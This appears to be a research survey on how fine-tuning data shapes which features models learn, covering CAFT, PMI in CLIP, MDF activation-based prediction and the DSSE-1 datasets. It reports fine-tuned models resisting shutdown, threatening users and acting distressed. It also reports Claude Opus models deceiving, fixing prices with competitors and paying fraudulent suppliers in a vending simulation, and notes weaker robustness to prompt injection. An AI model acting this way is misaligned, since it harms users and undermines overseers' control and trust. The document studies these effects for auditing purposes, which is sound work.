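Feature strength only partly predicts which feature a model learns to use. The result sometimes also depends on which feature values occur together. After training on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones, the model sorted by mood. After training on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones, it sorted by confidence. When the features had similar strength, retraining on the same data could change which one the model used, and in about 40% of runs it used neither.

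Naming the intended feature in the training prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely more on that feature, and so did adding passages that broke the correlation. The effect of these counterexamples depended on their number rather than their share of the data. In the lower-case pets example, an auditor could add prompts about pets with normal capitals and lower-case prompts about other subjects, each with the reply the model should give. These additions also separate the two features in the table, so their scores can differ.

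Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) is a method for cases where nobody can supply counterexamples. It uses SAE latents or principal component analysis to find directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, and removes those directions during fine-tuning so that the model can't rely on them.

The two toy tasks used to test CAFT had a misleading feature in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but gender and profession were perfectly correlated in the data. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, for example on sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to answer, but in training both questions in a prompt always had the same correct letter.

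When the test data reversed these correlations, ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronouns and on most combinations of questions. CAFT raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases. It didn't help when a question about subject–verb agreement was paired with one about pronouns, because it was hard to find latents that separated two such similar concepts. CAFT also needs somebody to decide which of the correlated concepts is unwanted, which an association score can't determine.

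### PMI and accuracy in an image model

These cases show that models learn some strong links, but they don't show whether higher scores generally go with larger effects. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) tested this for PMI across a wide range of word pairs. They studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and calculated PMI between words in the 400 million captions it was pretrained on.

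They kept only the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times, which avoids much of PMI's trouble with rare pairs. Two words that each occur in 10,000 captions would be expected to share 0.25 captions by chance, so sharing one by accident gives them a PMI of only 2. By contrast, in a dataset of 10,000 rows, two concepts that each occur only once, in the same row, have a PMI of 13.29.

Qu and Xie then generated about 200,000 images, each showing some other item alongside the object that CLIP had to name. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. This correlation must be between averages over groups of images, because a 14-point gap leaves most individual successes and failures unexplained.

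Low-PMI pairs might also produce stranger images that are harder to recognise for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other items onto ordinary photographs. On these photographs, the correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap on generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Fine-tuning on edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on other edited photographs, but made almost no difference on generated images.

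The association also affected LLaVA, which adds a language model to CLIP. LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to questions about items that often occur together, regardless of the correct answer.

This is good evidence that PMI can track what is easy for a model when the words are frequent. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where the dataset is far smaller and the concern is that the model will learn a new habit rather than fail to recognise something. Results were less uniform in fine-tuning experiments that varied how many examples carried a misleading feature. Models often, but not always, did worse when the feature was in 90% of examples than when it was in 10%.

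### Predicting a shift from the model's activations

Another method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF) by Wang and colleagues, uses the model before fine-tuning to estimate how training on a dataset would change its answers. They run the model on the training rows, record its activations at the last token of each row, and average them at every layer. They then add these averages, multiplied by a scaling factor, to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The answers should shift roughly as they would after fine-tuning.

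They tried MDF on the datasets from which people and language models had removed everything related to a target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MDF's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
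| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

MDF predicted the direction correctly in three of four cases, whereas keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data had detected nothing. But it greatly underestimated the size of the effect for Reagan, and it got the direction wrong for New York City. It predicted a slightly greater liking for New York, but the model almost never named the city.

The scaling factor is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues report the best result across factors from 0 to 8. If "best" means closest to the fine-tuned model, an auditor can't choose the factor that way before training. The choice matters. With 32 rows of the Reagan data, a factor of 2 gave 21.4%, but a factor of 3 gave 3.2% as the model began to produce nonsense.

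MDF takes fairly little computing time, between 18% and 27% of what fine-tuning took on Qwen3-14B. It also needs few rows. Four from the Reagan data were enough to show an increase, partly because every row in these datasets carried the hidden signal. Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

An average, like the single instruction that SALVE recovers, reflects what all the rows share, so it would barely reflect the pairing of pets and proverbs, which occurs in 1.2% of the invented dataset. MDF also adds the same numbers for every question, so it can't represent a habit that depends on the prompt. It also needs suitable test questions, because an auditor who never asks about leaders won't learn about Reagan.

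### Predicting side effects by reading the data

The largest test of prediction so far is DSSE-1, a collection of 6,575 datasets by Ye and colleagues. Each dataset raises the rate of one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user, acting distressed or resisting shutdown. An automated search produced 9,119 candidates by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Ye and colleagues kept those that still raised the behaviour above its normal rate when a stronger language model judged the answers.

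Many of the datasets look harmless. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. A search for links between prompts and responses can't count apologies or distress in this dataset because it contains neither.

The 21 machine-learning researchers who tried to predict the side effects chose from a list of the eight behaviours. In the headline scores for them and for the frontier model, an answer counts as correct if it names any behaviour the dataset induced. Most datasets induced several, which is why guessing would score 50%. Resisting shutdown appeared in 67% of the datasets, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers.

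| Scoring | Random guessing | Researchers | Frontier model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any behaviour the dataset induced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Much of the frontier model's 86% came from answering "resisting shutdown", but it still did far better than the researchers under the stricter scoring, which gives less credit for a single popular answer. An auditor should therefore count the data and also have a strong language model read it. But the model failed to identify the intended behaviour in 43% of trials, even when choosing from a list of eight. The task is harder without a list, and larger models weren't always better at it.

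The side effects also appeared in models other than the small one used in the search. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models from the Qwen and Llama families on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five, so it is reasonable to look for causes in the data. The figure was 53% for the datasets that had fooled all three language models used as auditors. Some effects did not recur when the researchers repeated the training, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

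DSSE-1 could also be used to test association measures, but its datasets have only about 150 rows each. With 3.8 billion pairs of SAE latents and a Bonferroni correction, even two latents that always occur together would have to appear in at least seven rows for their association to be significant. Comparing each latent's frequency with its frequency in a reference corpus requires far fewer tests.

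### The business-skills data for Claude Opus 4.7

Side effects like these have also appeared in a deployed model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, part of its training covered business skills and robustness against other AI systems that try to exploit the model. Anthropic left this part out when training the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour.

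Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent. For example, it was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in its code unreported. But it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hostile instructions. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that document, considers the removal of the training a likely cause.

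Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off in a simulated vending-machine business. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. It still fixed prices with competitors, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other deceptive behaviour it had seen in recent Claude models, such as lying about refunds.

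These comparisons can't isolate the effect of one dataset, because the two versions may differ in other ways. Andon Labs had also seen deceptive business practices in Opus 4.6, so the data for Opus 4.7 may not fully explain the results. Still, the results are consistent with a dataset in which shrewd bargaining and dishonesty occurred together. Dropping the whole dataset would remove the useful bargaining skill along with the dishonesty.
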